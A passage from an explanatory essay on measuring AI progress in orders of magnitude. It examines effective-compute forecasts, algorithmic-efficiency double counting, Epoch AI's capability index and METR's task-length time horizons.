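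Adding the current figures gives 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs, or about 15×, a year. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, that comes to 5.7 OOMs, near the top of Aschenbrenner's range. Even if this projection turns out to be right, it would confirm only the amount of effective compute. He based his separate claim about whether that amount is enough for AGI on how reliably models had improved with each earlier OOM.

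He acknowledged that the error bars were large, partly because developers might run out of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public collection of web pages held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can repeat text, but the benefit disappears after about 16 passes. If text ran short, an extra OOM of compute would improve models less than it used to. Aschenbrenner guessed that developers would solve the problem.

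### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The sum treats an OOM of efficiency as equal to an OOM of compute, whatever the size of the training run. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the methods introduced from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency by about 20× (1.3 OOMs) for a run of 10^16 FLOP. It extrapolates to a gain of 3,360× (3.5 OOMs) for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023.

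The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of those 3.5 OOMs. Chinchilla scaling corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Aschenbrenner counted it as a gain of at least 3× and noted that the gain was larger at larger scales, but he left this dependence on scale out of his sum.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models rises 63% a year (0.21 OOMs) relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant 2× advantage.

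Aschenbrenner's sum therefore risks double counting. The GPT models are all Transformers, so the improvement that came with each OOM of compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 already reflects how well Transformers scale. If his 0.5 OOMs a year also includes the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, the sum counts that advantage twice. Subtracting 0.21 would leave 0.29 OOMs a year, or 1.2 OOMs over four years instead of 2. The correction could be smaller or larger, since the 0.21 rests on an extrapolation and nobody knows how much of it is in the 0.5.

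Improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of several changes separately, and the product of these gains was 21.7× (1.34 OOMs). When they made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9× (0.90 OOMs). Adding OOMs gives the right total only if researchers measure each improvement with the earlier ones already in place.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, however, tried formulas in which better methods change how quickly performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible in its data. Ho and colleagues also assumed in their 2025 analysis that gains don't depend on scale, but only because they lacked the data to test this.

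Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Within the Transformer family, their results fit Aschenbrenner's method fairly well. A modern Transformer had a small advantage over one built with older components, and that advantage stayed about the same at every size they tested, so it can be added.

Efficiency may depend on compute in another way, because researchers need compute to find better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. Suppose an electricity shortage halves the growth of training compute from 0.70 to 0.35 OOMs a year. If efficiency keeps growing at 0.48, the total is 0.83 and gaining 5 OOMs takes 6 years. If efficiency growth also halves, the total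 is 0.59 and it takes 8.5 years. Sevilla's example of an investment freeze left the other growth rates unchanged, which makes such forecasts easy to calculate but probably too optimistic.

### Do algorithmic gains compound?

Extrapolating over several years assumes that each year's improvements multiply those of the year before. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, doubts that most of them do. He imagines a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Adding the OOMs gives a thousandfold increase in fruit. But if the farm started with equal amounts of each, it now grows only ten times as much fruit, an increase of 1 OOM instead of 3.

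He argues that many algorithmic improvements help only with the models and tests of their time. For example, a strict filter for training text may help a small model but leave too little text for a large one. Training data that raises scores on a particular benchmark helps little once developers move on to harder tasks. Cheaper computation, by contrast, remains useful for every later model.

Nesov prefers to compare old and new methods directly, on the same data. The paper that introduced Mamba, a rival to the Transformer, makes such a comparison. Nesov takes it to show that improvements to the standard Transformer added up to about 5× in six years, or 0.12 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner cites the same comparison as evidence of progress and reads it as 6×, which over six years would be 0.13 OOMs a year. The comparison leaves out mixtures of experts and better data, so the full rate must be higher,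 but it would have to be about four times higher to match Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

Defenders reply that the biggest improvements have lasted. Transformers still beat LSTMs in larger models, and Chinchilla scaling still helps. Cunningham and colleagues report that, because of algorithmic progress, matching GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text took 1/700 as much training time in 2026 as in 2019. That is 2.8 OOMs in seven years, or 0.41 a year, so gains toward this fixed target did compound.

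But training a small model to match GPT-2 more cheaply only reproduces an old capability, and Nesov is concerned with the frontier. A method that works for small models adds to the effective compute of the largest models only if it also works for them. The 0.41 is therefore good evidence that old capabilities keep getting cheaper, but weaker evidence for the growth that Aschenbrenner extrapolates.

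### Putting unhobbling into OOMs

One of Aschenbrenner's examples of unhobbling is having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. Early models answered hard math problems immediately and often got them wrong, as a person would, but they did much better when they wrote out their reasoning first. His other examples are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, giving it a web browser, letting it work with longer documents, and using software that has it plan a task and check the results.

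He gives OOM-like figures for some of these techniques. Training on ratings made a small model as popular with raters as a model without that training that was more than 100 times larger, and written-out reasoning was worth more than a 10× increase in effective compute on math problems. Adding these up to 3 OOMs would be a mistake, because the first figure compares model sizes based on how much people liked the answers, while the second compares training compute based on math scores.

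The compute equivalent of even a single technique varies from task to task. A calculator could be worth several OOMs in arithmetic and nothing in translation. If no model of any size could do a task without the technique, the equivalent would be infinite. Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as compute and efficiency, though he thinks the gains are roughly similar in size. He cites tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the same underlying GPT-4 model completed 5% of tasks in its raw form, 20% as released, and nearly 40% with later improvements.

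Some unhobbling also moves costs from training to use. Aschenbrenner suggested that models might one day think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds, an increase of 4 OOMs. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that ratio, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth 3.3 OOMs of training, which he rounded to 3. But a developer pays for training only once, whereas the extra thinking would make every task cost users 10,000 times as much at a fixed price per token.

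Reasoning models have since shown that this trade-off matters. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. In data on difficult math problems, he found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain needed a larger increase in tokens than the last.

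Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs a year covers only improvements to base models, the models that come out of pretraining. The more recent estimate of 1 OOM a year in Epoch AI's newsletter includes later phases of training, which account for some of what he calls unhobbling. An updated forecast that uses the newer rate and then adds a separate bonus for unhobbling would count part of the progress twice.

### What another tenfold increase buys

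Most people care about effective compute only because of what the resulting models can do. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tries to translate increases in effective compute into those capabilities. It considers a period after AI systems have fully automated AI research, when better algorithms could add several OOMs in a year. A developer could then use each OOM to run more copies, run them faster and make them more capable, and the post proposes one plausible combination of the three.

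| Gain | From 1 OOM | From 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3× | About 700× |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25× | About 4× |
| Rank among human professionals | 20× | 64 million× |
| Ability, as an alternative to rank | 1.2 standard deviations | 7.2 standard deviations |

A 20-fold improvement in rank would take a system from the level of the 1,000th-best software engineer to that of the 50th-best. Once a system passes the best human, the author imagines comparing it with the best person from many Earths. He prefers standard deviations for systems far above human level, because perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could match the best Go programs.

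A standard deviation here describes how widely ability varies among people in a profession. On exams with known human score distributions, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, which the author thinks had 1 to 1.5 OOMs less effective compute. That is 0.7 to 1 standard deviation per OOM, a little below his figure of 1.2. Estimates based on the relation between brain size and IQ (2 to 6) and on the training of AlphaGo Zero (2 to 4) are higher. He calls the post speculative and the error bars huge.

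Progress can also be stated in years. Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of how AI could speed up its own development, measures it in years of AI progress at the average pace of 2020 to 2025. The Redwood post makes a similar conversion. Its author expects about five years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation, which is 6 OOMs at a rate of 1.2 OOMs a year. That rate is almost exactly the sum of the current rates for compute and efficiency.

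Davidson uses years because effective compute becomes ambiguous if AI developers discover a much better way to build models. Suppose that doubling compute under the new approach improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. The same improvement is then worth 3 OOMs of today's compute but only 0.3 OOMs under the new approach. A year of progress at the 2020–2025 pace is the same amount of improvement under either approach.

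Measuring progress in years also avoids double counting, because it doesn't require dividing progress into compute, efficiency and unhobbling and then adding the parts back together. But a forecaster needs those parts to estimate the effect of a chip shortage. The reference period also has to stay fixed, because if AI speeds up research before fully automating it, the latest calendar year will contain more than one year of progress at the old pace.

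### The cost that a logarithm hides

Counting OOMs can make rapidly growing compute use look like a series of equal steps. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Ord, points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Each was noticeably better than its predecessor, but people would normally expect that from 70 times the resources.

Ord illustrates these diminishing returns with OpenAI's 2020 research on scaling, which tracked test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving it required doubling compute 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase, or 6 OOMs. By the same formula, 1 OOM reduces the loss by 11% and Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs would reduce it by 44%.

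Better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing this relationship. If methods improve 3× in a year, a developer can reach any given loss with a third of the compute, but halving the loss still takes a million times more compute. If 2 of Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs come from algorithmic efficiency, the developer has to increase compute 1,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold.

It also matters which axis is logarithmic. A logarithmic vertical axis can make explosive growth look modest. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, warns that charts of AI performance often put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where a straight line makes diminishing returns look like steady progress. In one such chart, the most expensive version of OpenAI's o3 model was three gridlines to the right of the cheapest version of its predecessor, o1, which meant it used more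 than 1,000 times as much compute. It cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person could solve for $3.

The usual reply, much like Sevilla's in the debate at Epoch AI, is that OOMs are the right unit for predicting performance if returns are logarithmic. But returns can be logarithmic on one scale and not on another. Test loss, exam scores and the money a model earns may all rank the same models in the same order but show different-sized gaps between them. Ord grants that the financial benefits could grow much faster than the technical scores, in which case spending 70 times as much might be a good investment. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply to his essays, raises the possibility of thresholds. A $100,000 query could be worth far more than 1,000 queries at $100 if it solved a research problem that the cheaper ones could not.

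Counting OOMs for only one part of training can also overstate how much total compute grows. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord estimates that developers can increase the compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, by about another 10× before it equals the compute for pretraining. This 1 OOM increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute only from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining amount, or 0.26 OOMs. The next tenfold increase would raise the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, or 0.74 OOMs, so the same step in reinforcement learning would require much more additional compute.

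Aschenbrenner expected 2 more OOMs of training compute after GPT-4 to require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and 3 OOMs to require more than $100 billion. He thought $1 trillion was close to the most anyone could spend. Beyond that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, whose growth he put at 2% a year. At that rate, or 0.009 OOMs a year, another tenfold increase in spending would take about 116 years.

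For this reason, he argued that forecasters should ask how many OOMs AGI requires before asking when it will arrive. He expected more than 10 OOMs of effective compute in the 2020s and much slower growth after the early 2030s, as spending reached its limit and the easier gains in chips and algorithms ran out. On this view, AGI is more likely to arrive in the 2020s than in any later decade, but if 10 OOMs are not enough, it could be a long way off.

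## Capability scores and task lengths

Effective compute is an input, so Aschenbrenner had to argue separately that the OOMs he counted would be enough for AGI. A forecaster who could measure what models can do could skip that step and extrapolate the measurement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, is one such measurement. Its highest value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the dashboard gives that rate only in points.

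### Why a ratio needs a true zero

An OOM describes a ratio, and a ratio between two values is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the quantity. This is true of FLOP, dollars and hours but not of degrees Celsius. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles the number only because the Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same change is a rise of 3.5%. Differences in Celsius can still be compared, since going from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large a step as going from 20 °C to 30 °C on both scales. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) uses the same comparison to explain what AI capability scores lack.

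The ECI has an arbitrary zero, like Celsius. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. Dividing 166 by 150 gives apparent growth of 1.11×, or 0.04 OOMs. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-6 Astra would have 66 and GPT-5 would have 50, and the growth would be 1.32×, or 0.12 OOMs. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score were set to zero, the growth would be 1.8×, or 0.26 OOMs. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 is 16 points in every case.

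A percentage score has a true zero, but it cannot exceed 100. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. One more doubling would take them to 92%, after which the score could not double again. The growth rate also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Successes rose by 0.30 OOMs, while failures fell from 77% to 54%, a drop of only 0.15 OOMs.

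Odds avoid both problems. The odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures, rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or by 0.46 OOMs. The odds of failure fell by the same number of OOMs. Odds also have no upper limit, which makes them useful for comparing models that score near 0% or 100%.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

Benchmarks typically go from too hard to too easy within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. The ECI links 41 benchmarks using models tested on several of them. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is probably harder, and a model tested only on the second can then be compared with one tested only on the first.

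Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above and 95% at three. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match the known scores, and Epoch AI then rescales C into points.

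Rates of improvement can be compared in points, because subtracting one score from another removes the arbitrary zero. The ECI's top score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, 2.3 times as fast as the 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. METR made a similar comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

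These comparisons assume that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI writes that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. Lewis objects that this equality is built into the formula. Other S-shaped curves would fit the benchmark scores about as well but would space the models differently. Using one of them would hardly change the models' ranking or the broad trend, but it could change the size of the gap between two particular models.

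Lewis also doubts that the speedup of 2024 is entirely real. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the newer benchmarks favor the skills that reasoning models have, the index could rise faster even if capabilities in general did not improve faster. He considers his evidence far from conclusive.

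### Twenty points per OOM

Dividing the 14 points a year by the 0.7 OOMs a year at which training compute grows gives 20 points per OOM. The unit is reasonable because, if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase in compute should add the same number of points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are also 20 points apart, so a reader might be tempted to conclude that a training run ten times as large would bring another improvement of that size.

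That would be a mistake, because the division credits training compute with all the progress of the period. Developers also improved their algorithms and data, and let models use more compute on each answer. The result depends heavily on which other factors one accounts for.

| Calculation | Points a year | OOMs a year | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress, training compute only | 14 | 0.70 | 20 |
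| All progress, with efficiency growing 3× a year | 14 | 1.18 | 12 |
| All progress, with efficiency growing 10× a year | 14 | 1.70 | 8 |
| Models that don't reason at length, training compute only | 6 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Share of progress that Ho and colleagues leave to compute | 6.4 | 0.70 | 9 |

The last row uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods account for a little over half of frontier progress. Their range for that share is wide enough to allow anything from about 2 to 16 points per OOM. The estimate also comes from earlier models, so it may not apply to the period since 2024.

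Anthropic's recent progress is more direct evidence against a fixed exchange rate between compute and index points. METR was confident that the faster rise in the company's index was not caused by faster growth in compute. If compute grew no faster while the index rose 1.9 times as fast, each OOM of compute came with at least 1.9 times as many points as before. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

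The two rates also describe different models. The compute trend starts in 2020, and its largest known training run is from July 2025, while the ECI trend starts in September 2024 and includes models from 2026. Measuring a real exchange rate between compute and ECI scores would require families of models like those that Ho and colleagues studied, all given the same thinking time.

### Task lengths in hours

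METR's time horizon is a capability measure with a true zero. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined it as the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which amounts to averaging in OOMs. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. In March 2026, METR set out the formula it fits to the results:

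p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. The difference is that METR gets the difficulty of each task from a clock, while Epoch AI has to infer it from the scores. Because h is in hours, METR's trend can be converted into OOMs.

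The 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5's horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and recalculated the trend. The table gives the old and new rates. The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which attributes it to METR's original plot. However, Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months.

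| Period and task suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | OOMs per year | Annual multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, old and new suites combined | 196 days | 0.56 | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days (129 to 211) | 0.67 | 4.6× |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days (107 to 161) | 0.84 | 6.9× |
| As reported in November 2026 | about 4 months | 0.90 | 8× |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 1.01 | 10× |
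| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 1.24 | 17× |

The choice of starting year affects the growth rate most. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours, its successor a year later would have a horizon of 44 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 210 hours, or five working weeks, at the fastest. METR gives no interval for the two trends since 2024, which are based on the fewest models. It also calculated them before March 2026, when it corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to about 0.1 OOMs, so the true slopes are probably a little lower.

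Measured growth also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Measured growth between the two models therefore rose from 16× to 59×, although neither model had changed. METR describes the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, because the two are inversely proportional.

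### Fifty percent or eighty

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which can be much shorter. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 1.03 OOMs.

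Rearranging METR's formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which puts it 0.602/β OOMs below the 50% horizon, h. If β is the same for every model, the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, with the same OOMs per year, and a stricter standard only delays the date at which models reach a given length. For a gap of 1.03 OOMs, the delay is 22 months at 0.56 OOMs a year and 10 months at 1.24. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, so Marcus's objection affects the horizon's level much more than its growth rate.

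The formula is less reliable at higher success rates. For Opus 4.5, it gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it would need many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the 50% horizon depends partly on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and the fitted curve becomes flatter to allow for this. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

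### Above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, and the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimated.

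Estimates were already very uncertain below 16 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon has an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and he concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. The interval spans 1.12 OOMs, almost a year of growth at METR's fastest rate. Excluding the small minority of tasks that METR has made public lowers the 12-hour estimate to about seven hours.

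As with estimates of training compute, an error that changes every horizon by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and because the error would grow with task length, it would change the slope.

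METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

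Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In another note from January 2026, METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, a gap of 1.6 to 2 OOMs. A constant gap would only delay progress, as with the 80% horizon. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is growing for real research work. Using company data, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His evidence that the gap is widening covers only June to October at one company, which is too short a period for a reliable growth rate.

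### Does every doubling count the same?

In a growth rate measured in OOMs, an increase in task length from 1 minute to 2 counts the same as an increase from 8 hours to 16. Both are 0.30 OOMs, although the second adds 480 times as much time.

As a reason to prefer ratios, Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how hard the task is for that person. A mathematics student might need only minutes for an exam question that would take someone else weeks with the textbooks, yet few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. Studies of how long people take on tests also suggest that differences in ability multiply the time. If he is right, equal steps in difficulty correspond to equal ratios of time, and exponential growth in task length means steady growth in ability.

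The linear growth of the ECI and the exponential growth of METR's time horizon could reflect the same progress. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points of tasks completed. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points. At that ratio, a rise of 14 ECI points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or 0.84 OOMs, which is a doubling time of 4.3 months.

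A simple model of long tasks also supports comparing horizons by ratio. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, and a mistake that ruins the whole task is equally likely at every moment. Then a 50% horizon of 1 minute means one such mistake every 1.4 minutes on average, and a horizon of 8 hours means one every 11.5 hours. Doubling either horizon requires making these mistakes half as often. But the model is too simple, because it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

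By Lewis's figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every added minute counted as equal progress, this 426-minute gain would exceed all earlier progress in AI, which took the horizon from zero to 293 minutes. In OOMs, the gain is 0.39, which is large but not extraordinary.

The argument against comparing task lengths by ratio is strongest when the goal is to replace labor. Employers pay by the hour, so a system that can take over a 16-hour job instead of an 8-hour one saves eight more hours of wages. Going from 1 minute to 2 is also a doubling, but it saves only one more minute. Long tasks may also require skills that short ones don't, so a model could double its time horizon many times on short tasks without learning to revise a plan. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals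 a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

A steady doubling time also doesn't prove that each doubling represents the same amount of improvement, since the doubling time depends on how METR grades its tasks. The shortest quarter of the tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Lewis finds that the trend steepens near the point where the tasks change from single actions to longer projects. If the longer projects separate models more sharply, a doubling above that point represents a different amount of improvement from one below it, and part of the acceleration since 2024 comes from the change in task type. He makes the same criticism of the ECI, so the agreement between the two measures may partly reflect a shared flaw.
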